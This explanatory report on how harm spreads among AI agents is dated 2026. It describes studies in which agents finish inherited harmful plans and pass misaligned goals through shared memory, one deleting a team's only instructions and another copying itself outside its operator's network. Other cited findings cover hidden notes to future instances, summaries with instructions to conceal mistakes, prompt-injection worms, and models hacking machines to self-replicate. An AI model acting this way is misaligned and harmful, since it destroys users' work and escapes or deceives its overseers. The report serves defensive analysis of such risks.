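The weakness does not appear to be limited to OpenClaw. An adapted version of the package attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. However, some attempts to reproduce a cycle of infection have failed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that when the *EVOMAL* researchers tried to spread their attack through social media posts, it never reached a second hop.

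### Agents that inherit a harmful plan

An agent that is unlikely to start something harmful may still be willing to finish it. Wu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 20 scenarios, including a refund, a software release and the handling of medical records. In one version, the agent received a legitimate task. In another, someone directly asked it to do the harmful thing. In the third, the agent inherited a predecessor's task history and was told to continue. The predecessor had already decided on the harmful action but had not yet carried it out. The researchers counted only harmful actions that the agent completed.

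| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Inheriting a harmful plan led to more harm than a direct request did, by 5 to 45 percentage points. This is a fairer measure of inheritance than the headline comparison, between 0–5% harm on legitimate tasks and 40–95% after inheriting a harmful plan, which exaggerates the effect because the legitimate tasks contained no harmful request. Qwen3.8-27B carried out nearly all the direct requests even without an inherited plan. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was large and consistent, with nine scenarios becoming harmful and none becoming safe.

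Each model attempted each scenario only once per version, so a single result changes its harm rate by five percentage points. A model that causes no harm in 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true harm rate of up to about 14%. The harmful histories also came from a model the researchers had modified to refuse less. Agents in real networks may pass on less complete histories, which had much less effect in the experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when it inherited 25%, 50% or 75% of the history, although it mostly stalled or ran out of time instead of completing the task safely.

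Wu and colleagues propose that collective failures grow from rare individual failures that other agents copy. Their experiment supports one part of this proposal, that agents can be much easier to recruit than to corrupt from scratch. The experiment covers only a single hop, and the recruited agents did not go on to recruit others. The researchers write that their results "do not establish natural rare-event rates or demonstrate an autonomous cascade", where "cascade" means a chain of contagion.

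*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent would save a harmful or unwanted goal in memory and whether a second agent would then carry it out. The first agent had the goal but lacked the permissions or the opportunity to act on it. The second agent later started work with the same memory, ordinary instructions and an unrelated task. In one scenario, the first agent's goal was to delete a folder it could not reach. The second agent deleted the folder, destroying a team's only copy of its operating instructions.

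When the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, it succeeded through the second agent in 58% of runs. When they described only what the agent valued, and did not tell it to act or leave a note, it succeeded in 18%. Results varied widely between models. With an explicit goal, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 21% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Without the special instructions, no agent pursued the goal.

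A goal can spread even when the second agent runs on a different model from the first. In a scenario about an AI copying itself outside its operator's network, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. Eight runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that upgrading to a better model doesn't necessarily remove a goal the old one left behind.

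Unrelated sessions did not reliably remove the goals either. Das and colleagues placed up to 100 of them between the two agents. In eight combinations of model and scenario, the memory filled up with other notes, and in five the goal still worked at close to full strength after 100 sessions. The other three goals, which were the most harmful of the group, faded. In one case, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and saved a warning in the shared memory, which protected later agents.

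These results show only that such a handover is possible. The researchers searched for instructions that would make the first agent misbehave, so the success rates don't estimate how often agents do this unprompted. The experiment also stopped once the second agent had acted, so it did not measure whether that agent would spread the goal to others.

### Paths that nobody planned

Contagion can only happen if there is a path between agents, and operators may not know that one exists. Wu and colleagues looked for such paths in the software that developers use to test agents, where each test run is supposed to be separate. They examined 14 set-ups from 15 public code repositories and tried out some of the possible connections.

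Researchers found a working connection between containers in mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents in containers, software environments meant to be isolated from one another. With the default settings, two containers joined the same internal network. The researchers started a small service in one and read three newly generated codes from the other, using only the tools an agent would have. Turning off the second container's network access closed the connection.

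Other set-ups isolated agents to different degrees. Harbor, another testing framework, gave each session its own network, and the same experiment failed there. In SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, separate attempts at one task could use the same working folder, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some tests of web-browsing agents share websites and user accounts, where an agent could leave a message for a later run to find. Whether a developer's agents are isolated depends on how the developer has installed the test, so knowing which test it uses is not enough to tell.

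No AI model took part in the container test, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container. The audit shows that messages could pass between containers, but it doesn't show that agents would look for the path or use it. OpenAI's agents found such a path in 2026, when they used an internal software store as a message board.

Closing a known path may also lead agents to use another. When Das and colleagues removed the memory but left the agents a shared file system, the first agent wrote its goal into a file in 74% of sessions. Successful handovers still fell from 71% to 11% in the combinations they compared, mainly because the second agent had to come across the file and open it.

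### Why warnings stop some attacks and not others

In *Mind Viruses*, the harm spreads by open persuasion. The researchers gave one agent an idea or goal and a tendency to promote it, and that agent tried to convert the others through ordinary messages. Converted agents also saved the idea in files, so it survived when their working memory was cleared. In some cases the idea spread to the whole group and replaced its original aim.

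The spread was easy to prevent. The ideas failed to spread among agents that had been explicitly warned about self-spreading ideas, and Das and colleagues describe the protection from a brief warning as nearly total. The warning worked even though the researchers had refined the ideas specifically to make them spread. This is encouraging, since an operator can warn every agent at once at almost no expense or effort.

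Warnings worked much less well against *AgentWorm*. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models tested. Telling agents to treat outside text as information, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. Even a warning that named the settings files and told agents never to change them at another's request left it at 37%.

The difference probably comes from where the harmful text ends up. In *Mind Viruses*, an agent receives an argument from another agent and can compare it with its operator's warning. In *AgentWorm*, the attack gets into the same settings file as the warning, so the agent treats both as coming from its operator. *AgentWorm* reports that agents facing this conflict tended to follow whichever text gave more concrete steps, which was usually the attack.

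Controls outside the model were more effective, though not all of them stopped contagion. OpenClaw can restrict which commands an agent may run. This restriction blocked the harmful command every time, but agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without it. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would therefore miss the spread. A sandbox that discarded changes to the settings prevented both the harmful command and the spread in every trial, because the attack could no longer persist in them.

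The researchers then looked for these controls in OpenClaw settings that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the 14 active installations or 36 backups used either control. People who publish their settings may be less careful than most, so the true share of installations using the controls could be higher. But although the controls come with the software, they don't raise the share of resistant agents unless people switch them on.

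Notes that agents write themselves are harder to screen. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check each note before it entered the memory, which reduced successful handovers from 71% to 34%. The model caught openly harmful goals more often than those that resembled ordinary office policy. A note to average small shortfalls out of reports, for example, could be either a reasonable convention or a way to hide a missed target.

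### What has appeared outside these experiments

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its own models against attacks. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, they spread into emails, files and Slack messages, in some cases over several hops. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. The report suggests that self-copying can arise in training without a researcher trying to build a worm. It does not give a reproduction number for agents in ordinary use.

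On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 506 posts containing injections aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours, according to a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites. These posts were attempts, so estimating R would also require knowing how many agents read them, how many obeyed and how many of those then posted something similar.

There are also signs that agents leave instructions for themselves. Das and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 left "hidden notes to future instances of itself". They also cite OpenAI's reports of models that put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they write when a long task no longer fits in their working memory. Some of those instructions were to conceal mistakes. The model continues from the summary, so a bad instruction can outlast the text that first produced it.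 The instruction persists within one task this way, but it spreads between agents only if another agent receives the summary.

### What defences cost in cooperation

Agents collaborate by acting on what other agents tell them, which also allows malicious instructions to spread. Wu and colleagues report that *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a study of malicious instructions that spread over several hops between agents, found that defences which reduce the spread can also make agents worse at collaborating.

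*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that checked an assistant's memory of saved notes for instructions aimed at the assistant. In the main test, it flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 memories to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before placing an order. When the filter instead checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of those 24 and still caught every infected memory in the main test.

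That solution suits a private assistant, which should take instructions only from its user, but it would suit a team of agents less well. For example, a human resources agent may legitimately tell an IT agent to open an account for a new employee, even though it isn't the IT agent's user. A filter that blocked such instructions would stop the work, but one that accepted every instruction from the team's other agents would let through instructions from a hijacked agent.

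Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups coped better with a faulty member when agents challenged one another's work or an inspector reviewed their messages. Both methods keep the agents in contact, but the extra checking costs money and delays every message.

Some defenses also inconvenience users. *AgentWorm* describes an OpenClaw user who went back to an older version after finding that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day. The sandbox that stopped the worm completely takes less of the user's time, but it discards settings changes the user wanted along with the worm's because it cannot distinguish between them.

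## How harm reaches many systems without contagion

A filter that caught every injected instruction would not help against a cascade, because the agents that pass the harm on are working normally with a wrong price or a false report. A shared fault can harm many systems without any agent reading what another wrote.

### Agents that sell because the price fell

In a stock market, every order moves a price that all other traders read. If a hijacked agent sells heavily, the price drops, and agents that were not hijacked may sell because of the drop. Isolating the hijacked agent does not stop the others from selling. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, call this "propagation without compromise". They see the same pattern in law, when lawyers in good faith cite a precedent that a chatbot invented, and in hospitals, when clinicians trust a wrong entry in a patient's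 record.

The price-list error in the imaginary office stopped at 41 assistants because nobody used the invoices to set new prices. In a market, each sale changes the price, and the new price may cause another sale, so a cascade can sustain itself.

To measure this, Wang and Saxena first tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. The model always held 300 shares, and in half the situations it also read an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the report and the other two models sold in all of them, nearly always the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its shares were already losing money, and Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

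The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent decided every four minutes, roughly the time that TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, takes to decide. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash.

By itself, the fake report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used.

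Two hundred agents could cause a crash by selling half as many shares as the market absorbed in a steady sale. The steady sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by only 2.6%, about the drop at which the other traders buy 200 a second. The agents sell their 60,000 shares within four minutes, or 250 a second, which should lower the price by about $3.10 at a steady pace. But each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, and in the simulation an unsteady price makes each further order move the price more. When the researchers removed that extra sensitivity, or had each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, though 400 still did every time.

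The crash after the fake report is only partly a cascade, because the agents all read the same report and most would have sold regardless of what the others did. The runs without a report are better evidence of a cascade. When an outside seller pushed the price down by 2.6%, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the dip into a flash crash in 94% of runs. A larger sale caused a 9.2% fall on its own, like the one in the American flash crash of 2010, and a 17.3% fall with 400 DeepSeek agents present. Luna agents, which ignore price changes, made neither fall worse. Only the price connected the agents, so the difference between the two models measures the cascade.

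However, no agent in the simulation was hijacked, and Wang and Saxena found no study of how far one compromised agent can move a market in which other AI agents trade. Their agents also all kept to the same four-minute cycle. In runs where each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market 13% of the time after the fake report, but 600 agents crashed it 97% of the time. It took 1,500 agents to crash a stock that was five times as easy to trade. That number is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 would all have to trade the same stock on the same model's decisions.

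### Controls on the price instead of the agent

Since the agents are working as designed, the controls have to act on the orders and information that pass between them. Wang and Saxena tried a rule that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model's decision. It reduced the average fall after the fake report from about 9.6% to 1.1%, and it stopped the agents from deepening falls that outside sellers had caused. It also produced between 0.6 and 2.4 false alarms per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek or Gemini agents. Requiring a second source for any news stopped the sales after the fake report but did not affect sales that followed a fall in price.

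A stop-loss, a common safety device that automatically sells an investor's shares once the loss reaches a set level, made the cascade far worse. With it, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed others past theirs. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading did not have this effect.

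Some designs give agents a second shared channel besides the price. In StockAgent, one of 15 published systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed, every agent's forum post goes into the instructions of all the others the next day, so the fan-out is the number of agents minus one. The most resistant model in their comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed injected instructions in 10.7% of attempts. If each agent that obeyed also repeated the instruction, a forum of eleven agents running this model would have a kp of 1.07, which is above the contagion threshold. A false post without an instruction could affect more agents, because it contains nothing for injection filters to detect. The fake report in the trading test made the models sell in 77–100% of cases.

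### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading software did this kind of damage well before language models. On 1 August 2012, code that the American broker Knight Capital had stopped using years earlier started running again on one server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

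Knight's failure began as direct action. One firm's system sent all the orders, so stopping that system was enough to end them. In the simulated market, hundreds of agents with different owners send the orders, and no owner could end the crash by switching off one agent.

The closer parallel between Knight and AI trading systems is the lack of effective limits on trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's controls had not stopped the erroneous orders from reaching the market. Wang and Saxena examined the seven AI trading systems in their review that had released their code and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These systems are research prototypes that cannot place real orders. A firm that connected one to a brokerage account could add the limits, but it would have to know they were missing.

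### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so the same input gives every copy the same probability of each possible answer. Their answers can still differ by chance, but if the model gets a question wrong nearly every time, nearly every copy will get it wrong.

Suppose that each of n agents causes losses with variance σ², and that the losses of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss per agent is then

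σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent agents, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ρ at 0.3, the variance is 0.37σ² for ten agents and still 0.30σ² for a thousand. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar lower limit for the average loss in the worst cases, and conclude that only preventing the harm or depending less on the shared model can reduce it. Their illustrative numbers do not show how high the limit is for real agents.

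Using different models helps less than one might expect. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

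Another study they cite found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If that figure follows the formula above, the average correlation between forecasters was about 0.68, and adding more similar forecasters would never raise it above about 1.5.

In the trading test, the benefit of using a different model depended on which false report the models read. All three models sold their whole holding after reading a fake press release from 2000, which had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. After reading a false news-agency message that hackers posted on Twitter in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 96% of cases, but Luna almost always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. A market with some Luna agents would therefore have had some protection against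 the Twitter message but none against the press release.

### A common environment that turns many agents at once

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson extends this argument from mistakes to harmful goals. A company's agents may all work on the same codebase or read the same popular website. If text there makes one agent start pursuing a harmful goal, it may do the same to every other agent that reads it. The text could contain a backdoor trigger (a phrase that training has tied to hidden behaviour) or just an idea that agents find persuasive. Anderson calls the result a "sudden turn" by a large group.

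Such a turn could look like a conspiracy even if no agent had contacted another. It would not require the agents to have a lasting secret goal either, so a developer could not rule it out by showing that its models had none. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because whatever turns the agents could also turn a monitor built on the same model.

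Anderson also cautions that the effect of a common environment is hard to isolate in the main example, the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents exchanged messages and had probably been looking for ways to cheat beforehand. Several explanations fit the agents' behaviour, and they imply different amounts of correlation between copies and between models. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination by agents waiting for a signal.

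The trading test is cleaner evidence that one text can influence many agents at once, because those agents never exchanged messages. But selling shares on bad news is an ordinary decision, so we can't infer much from the test about how easily a text could give many agents a harmful goal.

### Reach without a single hop

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's servers delivered the file to each computer, and no crashed computer passed anything to another. The fault therefore reached only computers that had CrowdStrike's software installed and were online to receive the file.

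In November 2025 a shared fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, turned into a cascade. According to News Ghana's *Cloudflare Software Bug Disrupts Major Websites Across Globe*, a database change doubled the size of a file that the company sends to every machine in its network, and the software that read the file crashed. Websites that relied on those machines, including ChatGPT, then failed though they had no fault themselves. Cloudflare, which at first suspected an attack, restored most traffic in about three hours by stopping distribution of the file and going back to an earlier version.

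A supplier can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few machines first. This works if the fault appears quickly, as it did in both these cases, but not if the faulty code runs normally until some rare condition arises.

### Three tests that tell the routes apart

An investigator can look at when systems failed, in what order they failed, and what happened when someone cut the links between them.

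| Route | When systems fail | Which fail first | Effect of cutting links between affected systems and others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct action | At the pace the source can work | Those the source picks | None, unless it cuts off the source |
| Contagion | Slowly, then faster until few are left | Contacts of affected systems | Slows or stops the spread |
| Cascade | After a delay at each dependency | Suppliers before users | Protects the systems beyond the cut |
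| Shared fault | Together, or as each meets the trigger | Those that meet the trigger first | None |

Timing is the weakest evidence of whether failures spread from one system to another. A self-copying program that waits for a set date can make thousands of machines fail at the same second, and a shared fault that appears only under heavy load can make them fail one by one. The order of failures is better evidence, but only if the logs are complete and their clocks agree. The best test is to cut the links between systems and see whether the failures stop, though this can mislead if the cut also removes a common trigger. For example, disconnecting agents from the internet would stop them reading a harmful website as well as messaging one another.

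### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks. He also told Fox News that a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Some people suspected a single attack by AI, and *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reported panic buying of generators and emergency supplies in the United States and Britain.

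Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes a Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the defect came with a fix that began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers began to fail, and the system sent their traffic to healthy ones. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies the 80% figure only to North America.

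If a share f of the servers is down and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load. That is 1.16 times with 14% down, twice with half down and five times with 80% down. The outage was a shared fault, because the servers had the same defect. It was also a cascade, because failing servers passed their load to those still running, and a graph of the failures over time could easily be mistaken for contagion.

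In Microsoft's Outlook outage, the barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but they failed for a separate reason. We therefore can't tell from this case what cutting the links in time would have done. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and a partitioned gateway, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*.

Cutting the links gave clearer evidence against contagion at the FAA. The trouble began on the afternoon of 13 November, during work on a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that old network equipment became unstable under 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disrupted radio and radar feeds and affected 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. The network contractor, L3Harris, blocked El Dorado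 and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. If the affected centres had been generating the connection attempts themselves, as in contagion, blocking two sites would not have ended them. The evidence is imperfect because the FAA also switched off the broadcasting function on the routers at the two sites and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

The flood came directly from a few sources, and the harm then spread to airlines. They cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), although nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

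The origin of the flood is less settled. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said that investigators had not reached a final conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a router error and inadequate monitoring had contributed (Airways Magazine, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*).

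Less is public about the failure at JPMorgan Chase. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that a software bug in the bank's own hardware slowed transactions on 16 November, but does not explain how the failure spread inside the bank.

The evidence counts against a single attack on all three tests. The failures began on different days. Investigators have reported no dependency that carried the failure between organisations. Blocking two sites stabilised the FAA's network while Microsoft was still repairing its servers, and Microsoft recovered by reversing its own code change. Microsoft said that neither cyber activity nor AI agents had caused its outage, and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*.

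AI could still have had a weaker influence. *Wave of global tech outages* summarises a Guardian report in which experts blamed old infrastructure and the pressure to patch software quickly as AI models uncover more flaws. Hurried patching could make accidents more frequent in many organisations without linking one accident to another. None of the explanations that Microsoft, the FAA or L3Harris has given for the November outages supports hurried patching as a cause, though it may have contributed to other outages.

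### What partition can contain

Suppose a company runs its AI service on eight servers, and each customer uses two of them in case one breaks. One customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. If the servers form four fixed pairs, the request crashes one pair, and 25% of customers lose the service.

The company could instead give each customer one of the 28 possible pairs (8 × 7/2), with equal numbers of customers on each. Only customers with the same pair as the faulty one, about 3.6% of the total (1/28), lose both servers. Another 43% or so (12 of the 28 pairs) share one server with the faulty customer and can keep using their other one. The remaining 54% are unaffected. Engineers call this method shuffle sharding.

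The company loses two of its eight servers either way. With shuffled pairs, 3.6% of customers lose both their servers and 43% lose one, which again adds up to 25% of capacity. Shuffling helps by spreading the loss so that nearly every customer has a server left. This works only if the six remaining servers can carry a third more traffic than usual. At Microsoft, extra traffic from failed servers brought down the healthy ones.

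Shuffled pairs can also make contagion worse. Suppose an infected server could infect the agents of every customer using it, and those agents could then infect their customers' other servers. Fixed pairs would confine the infection to 25% of customers, but the overlaps between shuffled pairs would give it a path to all eight servers.

Neither arrangement helps if all eight servers run the same faulty model and the trigger reaches them all. Partitioning limits how many servers one customer's request can reach, but in this case each server receives the trigger from its own customers. If the trigger is the bank's new date format from the office example, all 28 pairs fail, and an insurer that covered the customers would receive all their claims at once.

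To survive this, the company needs a second model. If four servers run model A, four run model B and each customer gets one of each, a fault in model A leaves every customer with a working server. This arrangement allows only 16 possible pairs, so a single customer's bad request cuts off 6.25% of customers instead of 3.6%. That increase is worth accepting if the two models fail on different inputs. If both misread the new date format, just as all three trading models treated the fake Emulex press release as real, every customer still loses the service.

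## How fast harm can spread

Two outbreaks can have the same reproduction number, R, and move at completely different speeds, because R counts how many others each affected agent affects, not how long that takes. Speed also depends on the generation time, T, the average time between an agent's being affected and its affecting the next. If every generation takes exactly T, then t/T generations fit into a time t, and the number of newly affected agents grows by a factor of R^(t/T). Setting that factor to 2 and solving for t gives

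doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

With R at 2, the doubling time equals the generation time. R was roughly 1.3 early on in the file-sharing experiments for assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, which gives a doubling time of about 2.6 generations. With R at 1.05, doubling takes 14 generations. If R is 1 or less, the number never doubles.

Twenty doublings turn one case into just over a million. With R at 2, that takes 20 minutes if a generation lasts a minute and 20 days if it lasts a day. Halving the generation time always halves the doubling time, but the effect of raising R depends on where it starts. Raising R from 1.05 to 1.3 cuts the doubling time by more than 80%, while raising it from 4 to 8 cuts it by only a third.

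The formula slightly underestimates the speed when generation times vary, because agents affected early can affect others before the slower transmissions happen. Suppose each agent affects one other agent after half an hour and another after an hour and a half. The average generation time is still one hour and R is still 2, but the number of affected agents doubles every 54 minutes instead of every 60.

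### Three worms without AI

A worm is a program that spreads by itself, using each infected computer to send copies to others. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one of the first on 2 November 1988. Within 24 hours, it had reached roughly 10% of the computers then on the internet through flaws that administrators knew about but had not fixed, according to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* (Edwards, 2026). The worm hindered its own spread by repeatedly copying itself onto machines that already had it, until many were too overloaded to do anything else. It could also run on only a few types of Unix machine.

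Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours in July 2001, doubling roughly every 37 minutes. It had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply, and most addresses never replied. Slammer, which spread in January 2003, needed no reply and fitted into one packet of about 400 bytes, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

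At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would have taken less than two and a half minutes to spread from one machine to the roughly 75,000 it infected. It took longer because its traffic clogged the networks and because fewer and fewer of the addresses it tried belonged to machines it could still infect. No person could have intervened in time. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but the owners of those machines had not installed it.

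### What sets the pace for AI systems

When harm spreads between agents, the generation time includes the time until the next agent reads the harmful text, the time its model takes to act on it, and any wait for a person. Suppose an agent reads its messages every ten minutes, its model takes one minute, and an employee takes four hours to approve what it sends. The generation time is then 251 minutes. A model ten times as fast would cut that by less than a minute, but removing the approval would cut it to 11 minutes. An operator who automates the approval to save an employee's time could therefore make an outbreak more than 20 times as fast, even if R stayed the same.

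A worm that runs on an AI model also has to find enough computing power. Slammer could use any machine it infected straight away, but a language model may not fit on a cheap device. Suppose a model needs 15 devices working together, and each group of 15 captures one new device every 4.8 hours. Each group then takes three days to capture enough devices for another, so the number of groups doubles in that time. If a single device could run the model and capture others at the same rate, the number of infected devices would double every 4.8 hours.

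Size also affects how easily an AI system can copy itself. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* object that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good objection to worms that carry the largest models, but small models are much easier to move. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which a home connection could upload in half an hour at 20 megabits a second. An agent that calls a model running elsewhere has even less to copy. *personality self replicators* points out that a few text files define an agent like OpenClaw, so it can copy itself easily but depends more on outside resources. A company that supplied the model could cut off every copy it recognised.

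A more capable model can spread faster on the same hardware because fewer of its attempts fail, and failed attempts take time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, while the later Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% when copying Qwen, an open model. If attempts take equally long and failures can be repeated, the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from about 17 to just over one. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33%, so the hacking and copying abilities that limit a worm's speed are not confined to the largest models.

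### Seven days in a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto, that generates a separate attack plan for each machine. It used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time.

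On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share under its control as 73.8%, which matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified. The longest chain in each run averaged about five hops.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine. Most failures occurred because it chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. Once in control, it started a copy 88% of the time, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. Where an attempt failed, other copies tried again.

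The number of infected machines grew linearly at first and then slowed. The worm went from one machine to half of 33 in five days, or about 30 hours per doubling, but it would be wrong to use that figure to predict an outbreak among a million machines. A network this small starts to run short of easy targets almost at once, so the experiment can't show whether growth would have become exponential in a larger one.

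The conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness planted by the researchers, none ran software to detect or block attacks, and each could reach all the others. A shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all the copies, including those on machines that could not have run it themselves. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster than it would for an attacker with one machine able to run the model. In a separate test, the worm installed both itself and the model on a captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts, so it could in principle have supplied its own computing power. But the researchers left out anything that would have helped the worm hide, and a better model would probably have made fewer coding mistakes.

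### Small models on household devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether such a worm could work without data-centre hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they report that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of copying themselves, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

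The researchers' worm would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the team ran a relatively large model, slowly, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that parts of the copying process could take days on weak hardware. It adds that the researchers had removed some security measures from the test network and did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres.

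Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, thinks the tests left out the hard part. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the break-in step was trivial and that the network was only an emulation. He also objects to calling a model split across several devices "self-replicating" in the way a worm or virus is. The Toronto experiment partly addresses his criticism of the break-in step, since its worm had to find and use a different weakness on each machine, but that worm relied on data-centre GPUs. No experiment has yet combined varied break-ins with cheap household hardware, and the end-of-2026 projection assumes that a model small enough for that hardware will also be good enough at the break-ins.

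### Speed against breadth

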